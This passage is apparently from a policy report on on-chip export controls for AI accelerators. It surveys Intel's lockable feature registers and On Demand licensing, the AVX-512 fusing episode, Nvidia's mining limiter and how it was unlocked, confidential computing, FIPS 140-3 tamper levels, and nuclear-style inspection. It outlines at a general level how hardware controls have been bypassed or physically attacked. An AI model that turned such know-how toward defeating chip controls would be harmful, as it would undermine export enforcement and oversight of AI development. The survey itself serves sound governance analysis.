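The lowest tier consists of commercial actors trying to avoid licence fees or reporting requirements. They are likely to attack a control's logic rather than the silicon, for example by modifying weakly protected firmware, disguising their workloads or exploiting a mistake in how the chip checks licences. Ansari thinks these attacks can, in principle, be managed with signed firmware and verified start-up, which chips such as the H100 already have in some form. PadLock's register would not meet even this standard, because a company could change the setting by following VIA's manual.

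Above them are well-funded non-state groups in countries that tolerate them. These groups could make selective physical attacks, such as measuring a chip's power use to learn a secret or disturbing its voltage while it checks a licence. The H100's existing protections would help less against these attacks. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", since Nvidia designed them for cloud servers that several customers share.

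States make up the highest tier. They can edit individual chips in a laboratory, but a backdoor added during production remains the greater danger.

Ansari concludes that physical protection doesn't have to be perfect. For companies and non-state groups, getting round the control should cost more than complying with it. For states, an attack should leave evidence that outsiders can detect later by inspecting the site, cutting open sample chips or finding inconsistencies in a registry of who owns which chips. Ansari calls this tamper-evident assurance and models it on the IAEA.

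This is persuasive for a state that has signed an agreement and wants to appear to be keeping it. It is less persuasive for a state that obtains smuggled chips and has never agreed to inspections, because no inspector will see the evidence. Ansari's tiers rank adversaries by what they can do, while CNAS's three situations depend largely on how much an adversary minds being caught. A more capable adversary doesn't always mind less. A treaty member might have excellent laboratories but a great deal to lose from discovery, so detection may be enough. A smuggling ring might have no laboratory and little to fear once the chips have crossed the border, so a control on its customers' chips has to work without anyone watching.

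Inspection has technical limits as well. According to O'Gara and colleagues, smaller features and additional layers of wiring make it harder for an attacker to find and alter a chip's security circuits. They also make it harder for an inspector to find a hidden malicious circuit. An inspector who opens a sample of chips and finds nothing wrong will still have some doubt about both the sample and the rest of the production run.

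## What happened to switchable features in products already sold

Chipmakers have sold processors with switchable features for years, so there is a record of how customers, motherboard makers and sometimes thieves responded. The evidence is observational, since nobody chose the products at random or gave every attacker the same budget. It can still show that a mechanism works in mass production, or reveal a kind of failure its designers didn't expect. The operator's kernel has final control over the switch in PadLock, but in other products that control has moved to the firmware, the seller or the factory.

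### A register that firmware locks

Intel's processors have a register called IA32_FEATURE_CONTROL (MSR 0x3A) with enable bits for several features. One bit turns on VMX, the instructions that hypervisors use to run guest operating systems. Another turns on SGX, which lets a program keep code and data in a protected region of memory that even the kernel isn't supposed to read. Bit 0 is the lock bit. According to Intel's manual, once it is 1, any write to the register causes a general-protection exception.

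The usual VMX bit is bit 2, worth 4, so a register containing 5 has VMX turned on and locked. A register containing 1 has VMX turned off and locked. Even a kernel running at privilege level 0 can't change that 1 to a 5, but it can make the equivalent change to PadLock's register with one instruction.

Intel requires the firmware to set the lock after configuring VMX and before handing over to the operating system or to the start-up code on an add-in card. The locked value survives a reset as long as the power supply keeps signalling that its output is good. Cutting the power clears the lock, so the firmware can change the setting at the next start.

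The computer or motherboard manufacturer supplies the firmware, but the operator can usually choose the setting in a start-up menu. An employer can password-protect that menu to keep staff out. If the manufacturer leaves out the option, the owner has to accept the manufacturer's choice or find a way to replace the firmware.

One reason to lock VMX off is that malicious software could use it to hide underneath the operating system. Sean Christopherson mentions this risk in a Linux kernel patch for machines whose firmware never sets the lock. On those machines, Linux ignores the value the firmware left in the register. It turns VMX on only if the kernel was built with the KVM hypervisor, and then sets the lock itself.

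If the firmware has already locked the register, Linux cannot change it. Later Linux kernel code keeps the locked value and removes from the kernel's own list any features that the firmware disabled. Linux overrides firmware that turned PadLock off, but the lock bit forces it to accept firmware that turned VMX off.

Christopherson's patch also mentions Centaur and Zhaoxin processors, because KVM was already setting the same lock on them. So at least some later chips in PadLock's family had a lockable register for virtualisation. The public documents show no lock for PadLock, but the designers could probably have added one.

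A lock bit would let PadLock's switch restrict some people it can't restrict now, such as a customer who rents a whole server and runs a kernel directly on the hardware. The provider could turn the AES unit off in firmware, and the customer's kernel could not turn it back on. But whoever owns the server can still restart it and change the setting, so a lock bit alone would not help enforce an export rule.

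### Features that Intel sold by signed activation

Intel On Demand, which Intel first called Software Defined Silicon, gave the seller control of the switch. Intel sold 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon server processors with some accelerators turned off, and customers could pay to turn them on later, either through a one-time activation or by metered use.

The accelerators included QuickAssist, which encrypts, decrypts and compresses data. Like PadLock's AES unit, it is an encryption accelerator in x86 processors that can be present but switched off. But to turn on QuickAssist in an On Demand processor, the operator needed a message that the chip could authenticate.

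Box, an Intel engineer, described the procedure in *platform/x86* when he added the driver to Linux. The operator first writes a certificate containing an authentication key to permanent memory in the processor, then writes an activation payload, a token for a particular feature. According to the driver's Linux kernel documentation, the processor's hardware checks the payload against the key and updates its configuration if the check succeeds. The feature becomes fully active after a cold reboot, in which the machine loses power completely.

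Customers bought these payloads much as they would a software licence. According to Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand*, they read the processor's unique inventory number and enter it on a website, along with the server's serial number and an emailed code. The website produces an activation key for that processor. A customer with several keys must install them in the order they were issued.

Intel put most of the mechanisms in Petrie's licensing designs into processors that ordinary companies could buy, so those mechanisms are clearly practical to manufacture.

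The big difference is that Petrie's licences expire, while a one-time activation is permanent. Lenovo's instructions for moving features from a defective processor to its replacement don't include a step for turning them off in the old one, perhaps because the old one was broken anyway. An authoriser dealing with smugglers would have to worry that a chip reported as defective still worked.

The metered version was closer to a licence that expires. According to Intel's explanation, published by ServeTheHome, customers could turn features on and off as needed and pay according to use. The processor recorded how much each feature was used, and software could read these figures in a "meter certificate". This is a commercial precedent for measuring and billing for accelerator use, though the customers had agreed to the arrangement and could run most of the same work in software.

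On Demand did not last. According to TechSpot, Intel archived the programme's public code on 10 November 2025, which means it no longer planned to maintain it. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel also removed most of the related documents from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the feature is missing from the newer Xeon 6 processors.

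None of these reports attributes the closure to a security failure. Tom's Hardware describes customers who resented paying again for circuits already inside processors they had bought, and doubts that the programme ever became popular. The closure is therefore evidence about demand, but it is little evidence of how well the signature checks would have resisted a determined attacker, because few people had much reason to attack them. A customer who wanted QuickAssist could buy the activation or a different processor, while a buyer under an export ban has neither option.

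### Features that Intel fused off at the factory

AVX-512 is a set of x86 instructions that process 512 bits at a time, enough for sixteen 32-bit numbers. Intel's 12th-generation desktop processors, code-named Alder Lake, combined large cores that had the circuits for AVX-512 with small cores that didn't. Intel said at their launch in November 2021 that AVX-512 was not enabled.

Intel had not permanently disabled AVX-512 on some early Alder Lake chips. PC Gamer's *Intel kills Alder Lake AVX-512 support for good* reports that motherboard manufacturers let customers turn AVX-512 on if they first turned the small cores off. The manufacturers were Intel's business partners and competed with each other for customers who liked extra features.

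Intel responded with fuses, stating on its support page that it would fuse off AVX-512 on Alder Lake's mobile processors and most of its desktop ones. It acknowledges there that it had not done so on "certain early Alder Lake desktop products". Once a fuse has disabled the instructions, no firmware setting can turn them back on.

This small episode shows a weakness in any control that depends on another company's firmware. Intel could announce a policy for its processors but couldn't rely on every motherboard maker to carry it out. A regulator that asked for a control in server firmware would be relying on even more companies, some of them perhaps in the country it wanted to restrict.

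Fuses solve that problem by removing everyone's ability to change the setting, including the manufacturer's. This suits a permanent limit, such as a slower version of a chip for export, but not a rule that should apply only to some owners, because the manufacturer has to set the fuses before anyone knows where the chip will end up. Manufacturers also can't apply a new fuse setting to chips they have already sold, and the early Alder Lake processors stayed as they were.

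### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

The nearest thing to a use restriction on a mass-market accelerator was a limiter Nvidia put in its GeForce graphics cards in 2021. Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying the cards in bulk to do repetitive calculations for a reward, and people who wanted them for games couldn't find any. On 18 February, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, and that miners would be sold a separate line of processors without display outputs.

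The card's owner had no setting to control the limiter. The driver detected mining, and Nvidia's signatures were supposed to stop anyone from substituting a different driver or firmware. Notebookcheck quotes Nvidia's Bryan Del Rizzo as saying that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported that less than three weeks later, Nvidia itself released a developer driver that lacked part of the limiter. Nvidia confirmed that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it. But people had already downloaded the driver, which had no expiry date, and the cards accepted it because its signature was genuine.

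Petrie's firmware design is vulnerable to the same kind of mistake, because a signature proves who approved a piece of software but not whether they picked the right file. Nvidia's case shows that a leading chipmaker can make such a mistake within weeks, without an attacker being involved.

The damage was limited at first. Smith noted that some of the driver's other checks still worked and that the release was for Windows, while large mining companies mostly used Linux. Nvidia then extended the policy in May, when Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards would also have the limiter and would come in boxes labeled "Lite Hash Rate" (the hash rate is the speed of mining). Cards people had already bought would keep their full speed.

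In early 2022, intruders broke into Nvidia's network. According to Forkast, the group Lapsus$ was said to have stolen a terabyte of data and threatened to publish it unless Nvidia met demands that included updates to remove the limiter. Nvidia said it expected no disruption to its business. The secrets behind a control on millions of devices may all be on one company's computers, where intruders could steal them.

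On 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced that its software could fully unlock some of the limited cards. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) cites a Forbes report that this was the first full unlock. It also cites a video in which the software appeared to work. The cards that Nvidia began shipping in late May 2021 had by then been on sale for just over 11 months.

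Four months later, on 15 September 2022, the limiter lost its purpose when Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't need mining. By mid-October, Nvidia had released a driver without the limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed this by testing an RTX 3080 Ti on a related currency, Ethereum Classic. The card's speed rose from 75 million to over 103 million hashes a second. The old driver had therefore reduced its speed by about 27%, less than the half that Nvidia had announced for the RTX 3060.

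The limiter failed if Nvidia wanted to make the cards permanently useless for mining Ethereum, but it may have helped for much of a year if the aim was to make them less attractive to miners during the worst of the shortage. That effect is hard to measure because cryptocurrency prices were also changing and miners could buy other cards.

The limiter also recognised only Ethereum's calculations and a few similar ones, so miners could still mine some other currencies at full speed. Slowing AI training this way would be harder, because training and ordinary use of a model both consist largely of matrix multiplication, and developers constantly change their methods.

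### Confidential computing on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have a confidential computing mode that the operator can switch on or off, and an outsider can check its setting. The mode protects a customer's data and programs from the company that runs the machine. Nvidia introduced it with the H100, and its release notes list it as generally available on the newer B200 when a virtual machine uses a single GPU.

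The H100 has three settings. In "off", the GPU works normally. In "on", all the protections are active. "Devtools" imitates "on" without the security, so that programmers can look for performance problems. A control bit in rewritable memory on the card stores the choice, which makes the mechanism similar to PadLock's enable bit.

#### How the operator selects the mode and the customer checks it

Selecting and checking the mode takes several steps, which Nvidia describes in an introduction for developers:

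1. The host computer's hypervisor sends the GPU a command to turn the mode on. The server's management controller, a small separate computer for administrators, can do the same.
2. The host resets the GPU, and the new mode takes effect.
3. The GPU's firmware erases its memory and sets up a hardware firewall before it accepts a connection from the host.
4. The customer's driver runs in a virtual machine that the main processor protects from the host. It opens a secure session with the GPU and asks for an attestation report.
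5. The customer checks that Nvidia issued the GPU's certificate and has not revoked it, and that the report is valid and shows the right configuration.
6. If everything is in order, the customer lets programs use the GPU. When the customer has finished, the host resets the GPU and the firmware erases the memory again.

The certificate depends on a private key that is unique to each H100 and fixed in its fuses. Customers can have an online Nvidia service check the report, or they can check it themselves on an isolated network, though an isolated check might miss a recent revocation.

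In a large data centre, an administrator can set the confidential computing mode for many machines at once. Nvidia's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* explains how to do this with Kubernetes, a system for running software across a cluster. The mode is "on" by default, and the administrator can change it for individual machines.

#### What makes the operator's switch trustworthy

The operator can't access the customer's data while the customer is using the GPU. The operator can still turn the mode off, but only with a reset that erases the data. A customer who checks the report before sending anything therefore doesn't need to control the switch.

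This switch binds its operator even though the operator can set it, because the GPU's protected hardware reports the mode itself. PadLock's CPUID flags are unsigned, so they could not support such an arrangement.

However, the customer has power over the operator because it can withhold its data, and therefore its business, if the report is wrong. An export agency has nothing similar to withhold from a smuggler who already has the chips. The smuggler could leave the mode off, send no reports and use the GPU normally.

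The mode also protects the party that many proposed rules would constrain. Nvidia's current documentation describes one arrangement in which an AI company controls all the software on a rented machine. The machine's owner is shut out, but the AI company's administrators "remain trusted". If a regulator wanted to stop that company from training a forbidden model, the mode would mainly help the company keep its work private.

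An attestation report in its present form would show a regulator that a genuine GPU was running approved firmware in a certain mode, but not how much training the GPU had done. Nvidia disables all performance counters in the "on" setting because an attacker might use them to deduce a customer's secrets. Proposals to measure computation with those counters would conflict with this, unless the GPU let only its own security processor read them and reported totals too coarse to reveal much.

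The slowdown seems modest for most AI work. According to Nvidia, the GPU still computes and accesses its own memory at full speed. Encryption limits traffic between the main processor and the GPU to about 4 gigabytes a second, so programs that move a lot of data and do little computation on it slow down the most. Applications usually need no changes.

Nvidia leaves the GPU's own memory unencrypted because it considers memory inside the chip's package safe from "everyday physical attack tools". That assumption is sensible if the attacker works for a cloud company, but weaker if the attacker is a government laboratory that owns the chip. Researchers have since run laboratory tests of how well attestation withstands physical attack.

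### Apple's Secure Enclave

People who think locked hardware can work often point to the Secure Enclave, the security module in Apple's phones and laptops. CNAS calls it "highly reliable" in its December 2024 paper. No setting lets the owner override its checks, so the owner has about as little control as in any popular product.

The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) agrees that the Secure Enclave has largely held up in recent years but does not accept the conclusion drawn from it. He argues that anyone who wanted to defeat a control on AI chips would invest far more than people invest in unlocking iPhones. Designers of such a control should assume that an adversary will find and use every flaw in it.

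Rohlf may be underestimating the attackers that phones already face, since police forces and intelligence agencies also want to get into them. But an agency usually needs access to one phone for only an afternoon, while a company with smuggled AI chips needs thousands of them to keep working together for months.

By Rohlf's test, a design is good if the cost of defeating it rises at least in proportion to the number of chips. A design fails if every chip shares a software flaw, because an attacker can find the flaw once and use it everywhere. A design would pass if attackers had to extract a different key from each chip with special equipment. Nvidia's mining limiter failed the test badly in March 2021, when a single file that was free to copy defeated it on every RTX 3060 that met the file's conditions.

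Apple also has an advantage that a regulator would lack, because most owners want their phone's security to protect their messages and so install updates willingly. This lets Apple correct mistakes. Rohlf expects corrections to be harder when the chip is in an adversary's hands. CNAS is more hopeful about on-chip controls but agrees that existing products need strengthening. It recommends offering public prizes for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips, and introducing on-chip controls gradually, starting in less hostile settings.

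### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

Which of these controls failed depends on the definition of failure, so the fraction that failed can't simply be applied to AI chips. If a control fails when customers get past it, the mining limiter and Intel's first attempt to keep AVX-512 off both failed. If it fails when the manufacturer abandons it, the mining limiter and On Demand failed.

The choice of cases matters just as much. Researchers and journalists know about these products because something notable happened to them or because their makers published good documentation. Locks that nobody tried to open, or that an intelligence agency opened quietly, don't make the news. CNAS contrasts the Secure Enclave with the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the US National Security Agency that had serious security flaws and a built-in back door for officials. The record looks gloomy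 or encouraging depending on whether one starts with Clipper and the mining limiter or with the Secure Enclave.

The attackers' rewards also differed. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn a miner about $5 a day. If the limiter took away half of that, defeating it on 10,000 cards was worth about $25,000 a day, or $9 million a year. The secret project in Petrie's threat model has a billion dollars. But thousands of small miners could share one piece of software, while a secret project would have to do most of its own work without attracting attention.

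Nvidia's limiter also had to withstand attack for only about 19 months before a change to Ethereum made it unnecessary, while an off-switch with a key in its wiring would have to withstand attack for as long as anyone found the chip useful.

To calculate a meaningful failure rate, researchers would need a list of products chosen before the results were known, an agreed definition of failure, and attackers with known skills and budgets.

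## How tamper resistance is graded and what testing has shown

Product histories give no failure rate for on-chip controls, partly because nobody agreed beforehand on what each product had to withstand. In security certification, a standard lists the requirements in advance, and a laboratory checks a device against them. For hardware that holds secret keys, the main American standard is FIPS 140-3, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, which the US standards institute NIST published in 2019. It applies to cryptographic modules, meaning hardware, software or firmware that performs functions such as encryption and signing inside a defined boundary.

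To get a certificate, a manufacturer has an independent, accredited laboratory test its module. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then review the laboratory's report and validate the module if it conforms. Federal agencies in both countries accept validated modules for protecting sensitive information.

### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

NIST set several levels because a module might be in a guarded facility, an office or a completely unprotected location. The table draws on a summary by the testing company atsec (2019) and on AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide for designers who want their products certified.

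| Level | Physical protection | Required result of tampering | Check on firmware | Check on the person operating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | None | An approved integrity check | None, but roles must be separate |
| 2 | Opaque covering or enclosure | Visible evidence | Digital signature or a code made with a secret key | By role or identity |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or coating, with detection at covers and doors | Evidence, and the module erases its secrets | Digital signature | By identity |
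| 4 | Detection around the whole enclosure | Evidence, and the module erases its secrets | Digital signature | By more than one method |

Level 2 thus requires evidence of tampering, and Level 3 requires an automatic response. The *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009), which NIST later retired, describes Level 1 as suitable where guards and procedures already protect the module. It describes Level 2 as adding seals or coatings that an intruder has to break, or locks that are hard to pick.

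Level 3 requires detection circuits only on removable covers and doors, and the rest of the enclosure relies mainly on its strength. Level 4 requires detection across the entire enclosure. The top two levels also address attacks that push a module outside its normal operating conditions. According to AMD, a Level 3 module must either have features that protect it in such conditions or pass rigorous tests, while a Level 4 module must have the protective features and also resist deliberately induced faults.

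Erasing secrets, the required response to tampering, works well for a device whose value lies in its keys. Someone who breaks into a bank's signing device and triggers the erasure gets a device without its keys. But an AI chip is valuable for its arithmetic, which would still work after the erasure unless the designers had made it depend on the keys. A chip could therefore meet the Level 4 requirements for physical security and still be useful to a smuggler who had broken into it.

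### What a certificate promises

A FIPS 140-3 certificate means that a module conformed to the listed requirements when a laboratory tested it. NIST states that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), the latest edition of the standard on which FIPS 140-3 is based, contains a similar warning.

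Two of NIST's assumptions fit badly with controls on AI chips. NIST gives hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of adversaries, and aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. A government that wants to train a powerful model may value success far more than they would. NIST also makes the module's operator responsible for ensuring that security is sufficient for the owner of the protected information, but the operator of a smuggled AI chip is the person trying to defeat the protection.

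Certificates also go out of date. NIST scheduled those issued under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026, and it tells federal agencies not to choose new purchases from that list. The move doesn't change the device itself, but a regulator that relied on certified enclosures would need a plan for chips still running after their certificates had lapsed.

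### An enable bit, a firmware check and an enclosure compared

The levels apply separately to each area of security, so a device can do well in one and badly in another. The comparison below is informal and is not a certification of any product or design.

A plain enable bit like PadLock's would be at Level 1 for physical security, which requires only production-grade parts, and an ordinary processor is one. It would also not meet Level 2's requirement to authenticate the operator, because a privilege level doesn't establish the operator's identity or role.

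An enable bit could still be useful inside a better-protected system. ISO/IEC's 2025 edition describes attestation records that can include configuration settings, registers and fuse values. An operator-controlled switch would need this kind of record.

Requiring the manufacturer's digital signature before firmware can run resembles the firmware requirement at Levels 3 and 4. But if the chip has no seal or enclosure, its physical security is still at Level 1. Petrie's firmware-based licensing design roughly fits this description.

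A sealed enclosure that only shows evidence of tampering would be closest to Level 2 in physical security. One that also detects intrusion and erases its keys would be closer to Level 3 or 4, depending on how much of the enclosure the sensors cover. The levels don't obviously apply to the thousands of repeated security blocks in Petrie's off-switch, because they grade the protection around a module rather than the number of modules an attacker has to defeat.

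### What protection for an AI chip would need

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four Level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The manufacturers publish little about how their protections work, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the devices are very secure or just haven't faced a capable enough attacker. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

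AI chips are hard to protect with these enclosures. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), cooling and fast connections between chips are both difficult because heat and signals have to cross the enclosure wall. O'Gara and colleagues point out that much hardware security research concerns smartcards and small controllers, which use little power. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, run at billions of cycles a second and combine several pieces of silicon in one package.

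The term "tamper-proof" can hide how hard the problem is, because sources use it differently. O'Gara and colleagues reserve it for hardware that no relevant attacker has the skill and money to tamper with. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* applies it to a chip that is destroyed when someone breaks its enclosure, and estimated in 2025 that such a chip was one to five years away. O'Gara and colleagues would call that chip "tamper-respondent". It might respond to most attacks but miss one by a skilled laboratory.

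#### Letting heat out and keeping intruders out

Petrie and Aarne describe two places to put the wall of an enclosure. It could go between the chip and its cooler, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. Or it could surround the cooler too, but then air or liquid would have to pass through it. For air, they suggest a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path to the inside. For liquid, a sealed loop could carry heat to the wall, and a second loop outside would take it away.

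The enclosure could hold anything from one chip to a whole rack. A larger one is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip. But an attacker who got into it would reach many chips at once, and its larger surface would have more room for flaws.

#### Detecting an intruder when the power is off

A common way to detect an intruder is to put a mesh of conductors in the enclosure's wall and measure the mesh's electrical properties, which change if somebody damages it. Another is to send radio waves around the inside of the enclosure and look for changes in how they reflect. According to Petrie and Aarne, by April 2025 researchers had tested one radio prototype only with metal probes.

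Active sensors need electricity even while a chip is in a warehouse or on a ship. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a battery inside the enclosure and compare the problem to keeping frozen goods cold in transit. They also describe a method that needs no battery, called a physical unclonable function. The chip derives a secret key by measuring tiny manufacturing variations in its enclosure, which differ from one enclosure to the next. Damaging the enclosure changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer produce the key.

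Deriving the key may take seconds, and Petrie and Aarne consider this too slow to stop some attacks without active sensors. The key must also protect something the chip needs to work. If it protected the firmware, an attacker would need only one readable copy to restart every chip, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy.

#### Disabling the chip

An enclosure that enforces limits on future use would therefore need to disable the accelerator permanently, not just erase keys. Petrie and Aarne discuss several ways to do this. Stored electrical charge could damage important circuits, and designers could probably add the parts for this to existing products. Thousands or millions of antifuses spread through the chip would be very effective, but designers would have to build them in from the start. A more experimental option is a thin layer on the chip that produces intense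 heat when triggered.

Any of these would make false alarms expensive. If each chip had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm per day, as in the earlier example, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose ten a day, or 3,650 a year, which is nearly 4% of the cluster. The sensors would have to be far more reliable before a company would accept them, and making them less sensitive to reduce false alarms could give an intruder a better chance.

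#### Protecting the rest of the system

Sealing the chip does not protect its connections to other components. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. The workers were physically modifying accelerators on a commercial scale, though they did not have to defeat an enclosure. One possible defence is pairing, in which components check each other's identities and do not work in a new combination.

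O'Gara and colleagues also see an advantage in how quickly AI hardware becomes obsolete. If companies replace their chips every two or three years, and each generation fixes the flaws in the last, attackers must keep starting again. This would help against a company that buys the latest chips, but a buyer under an export ban can't count on getting the next generation, so it has more reason to keep the old chips running and more time to attack them.

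#### What remains untested

O'Gara and colleagues report that researchers have not extensively tested existing protections on the kinds of chip used to train AI models. They suggest starting with FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure, if AI chipmakers will not cooperate. Tests on FPGAs could show whether a detection circuit works, but would be weaker evidence of whether it survives beside an AI chip, which runs much hotter. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* also found limited evidence that tamper-proofing succeeds in practice.

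According to Ansari, nobody has tested the complete designs, flexHEG and the embedded off-switch, against physical attack, because neither has a working prototype. O'Gara and colleagues want a standard modelled on FIPS, with extra requirements for high-performance chips and for resisting attacks that deduce secrets from signs such as power use. Laboratories could test devices against that standard once prototypes exist.

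### Physical attack and confidential computing

Confidential computing is the closest thing to these designs in ordinary data centres, but vendors mostly do not promise that it will withstand a determined physical attack. Nvidia's assurance about memory inside the GPU's package, for example, covers only attacks made with everyday tools. Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its product was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. Ansari, citing the Confidential Computing Consortium, reports that such attacks are generally outside the scope of these systems.

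In 2025, researchers with physical access to the hardware defeated some confidential-computing protections.

A product can work exactly as its manufacturer promises and still be unsuitable for an export regulator if the manufacturer never promised resistance to physical attack. That resistance matters more to the regulator than to a cloud customer, because the regulator's control has to work in a building that the adversary guards.

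Software attacks matter too, because they can spread much more easily. Ansari lists attacks on SGX, Intel's protected region of memory, to warn that such protections are hard to get right. Ansari also describes automated tools that found flaws in protected environments on small controllers. People had already found and fixed those flaws by hand, so the result shows that the tools work, but not that they can find every flaw.

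These products may still be secure enough for domestic regulation, where Petrie and Aarne think a company would struggle to hide a major effort to attack them. They suggest the products could serve as a stopgap in an international agreement, alongside tamper-evident seals, additional sensors and intelligence agencies looking for signs of cheating.

### Tamper evidence and nuclear-style inspection

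If nobody can build an enclosure that keeps a state out, it may be enough to know afterwards that the state got in. This is the idea behind Ansari's tamper-evident assurance. The more chips a state alters, the more likely it is to be detected, because each altered chip gives inspectors another chance to find evidence.

Petrie and Aarne agree that tamper evidence is enough for checking what a chip has done, as long as nobody could tamper with many chips undetected. Tamper evidence would probably also be faster to build, since the enclosure may not need a battery or a way to destroy the chip. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and continuous video, and most data centres have cameras. Some Cold War seals turned out to be breakable, but secretly breaking and replacing thousands would be much harder than doing it once.

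Suppose an owner has tampered with 10% of the chips in a large data centre, and an inspector examines chips at random and always recognises tampering. The chance of finding no tampered chips is 0.9 after examining one chip and 0.9^44, or just under 1%, after examining 44. If the owner has tampered with only 1%, the inspector needs to examine 459 chips for the same confidence. Both sample sizes are manageable, but they depend on the inspector being able to choose any chip and recognise a careful alteration. O'Gara and colleagues warn that on-site inspections can only be so thorough.

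Inspections would be one part of a larger system. The IAEA combines them with records of nuclear material, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. Ansari matches several of these to measures for AI chips. For example, a chip registry would serve the same purpose as the records of nuclear material, and monitoring a site's power use would serve some of the purposes of environmental sampling. Inspectors would then have reason to visit a site that used far more power than its registered chips could explain.

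Ansari rates physical inspection as possible now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Ansari also cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception. Its designers said this level was not yet feasible.

#### When a state refuses inspectors

The weak point of the nuclear model is inspectors' access. The IAEA depends on states' consent, and Ansari expects any equivalent for AI to do the same. A hostile state can refuse inspectors entry or show them only some of its buildings. Chips are also harder to find than nuclear material, which gives off radiation that border detectors can pick up.

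If a state refuses inspections it agreed to in a treaty, the other parties can take that as a warning sign and respond by suspending their own obligations or stopping chip sales. Refusal is a much weaker sign if the state never agreed to inspections, because then refusing is normal.

Petrie and Aarne therefore call for a tamper response against adversaries who don't mind being caught. This is a harder problem, because an enclosure in a hostile state would have to detect every serious attack on its own, possibly for years, against people who could practise on as many chips as they were willing to destroy. Tamper evidence works well where inspectors can visit, but chips elsewhere still need strong protection.

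### From one chip to ten thousand

A successful laboratory attack proves that a particular protection can fail under the conditions of the test, and it can disprove a claim that the protection is unbreakable. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because it shows only that a particular team did not succeed with the budget and time it had.

Neither result gives the cost of defeating thousands of chips, which includes both developing an attack and repeating it on each chip. Suppose a laboratory spends $5 million learning to unlock its first chip. If each further chip costs $50,000 in labour and ruined hardware, unlocking 10,000 chips would cost about $505 million. At $100 per further chip, the total would be about $6 million. A paper reporting the first success could look much the same in both cases.

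Petrie and Aarne say that the cost per device is hard to estimate even for the best enclosures now on sale. To measure it, testers would have to attack a batch of identical chips and record how long each attack took and how many chips they destroyed. They would also have to check whether the surviving chips still worked together in a cluster.

The cost also depends on whether defeating one chip helps the attacker defeat others. Physically altering a circuit unlocks only that chip, but a copied signing key could be used on many machines until someone noticed and revoked it. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want each key to exist only inside its own chip, with a public registry that lets outsiders match the chip's reports to its recorded owner.

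## What experts, chipmakers and lawmakers say

Nobody has measured what it would cost to defeat an on-chip control on thousands of AI chips, so anyone deciding about these controls has to rely on judgement. Researchers have rated how ready the mechanisms are, and US lawmakers have drafted a bill that depends on some of them being ready soon. Ratings and votes influence which mechanisms companies build, although they don't test the mechanisms.

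### How ready the mechanisms are

The broadest set of ratings is in Ansari's April 2026 review. Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, collected hardware proposals from work published since 2022, merged the ones that overlapped and ended up with 20 mechanisms. Each has a rating adapted from technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that engineers use to describe how far a technology has come from idea to working product:

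- "Currently deployable" (levels 7 to 9) means that working prototypes or products exist.
- "Near-term" (levels 4 to 6) means that the mechanism needs engineering but no basic research.
- "Requires R&D" (levels 2 and 3) means that it is plausible but has no working prototype.
- "Speculative" (level 1) means that nobody has shown a clear way to build it.

Each rating reflects the most advanced publicly described version of the mechanism. Ansari chose the lower rating where sources disagreed. The table shows five of the mechanisms, all for monitoring how people use AI chips.

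| Mechanism | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Currently deployable | Each provider sees only its own customers |
| Software that recognises AI training | Currently deployable with cooperative providers; near-term against evasion | Little evidence on disguised workloads |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can split their work among providers |
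| Monitoring a site's power use | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | No working prototype of a secure design |

Most of the methods that are ready monitor the chip from outside, and several work only if a cloud company helps. In one line of research, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody had systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their training. Ansari also found no published false alarm rate for power monitoring, which a regulator would need before acting on unusual power use.

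The single rating for counting operations on the chip covers Petrie's security blocks, flexHEG and the performance counters that AI chips already have, so the label alone could mislead readers into thinking that all three are equally far off. The remaining research problem is producing a count that the chip's owner can't falsify.

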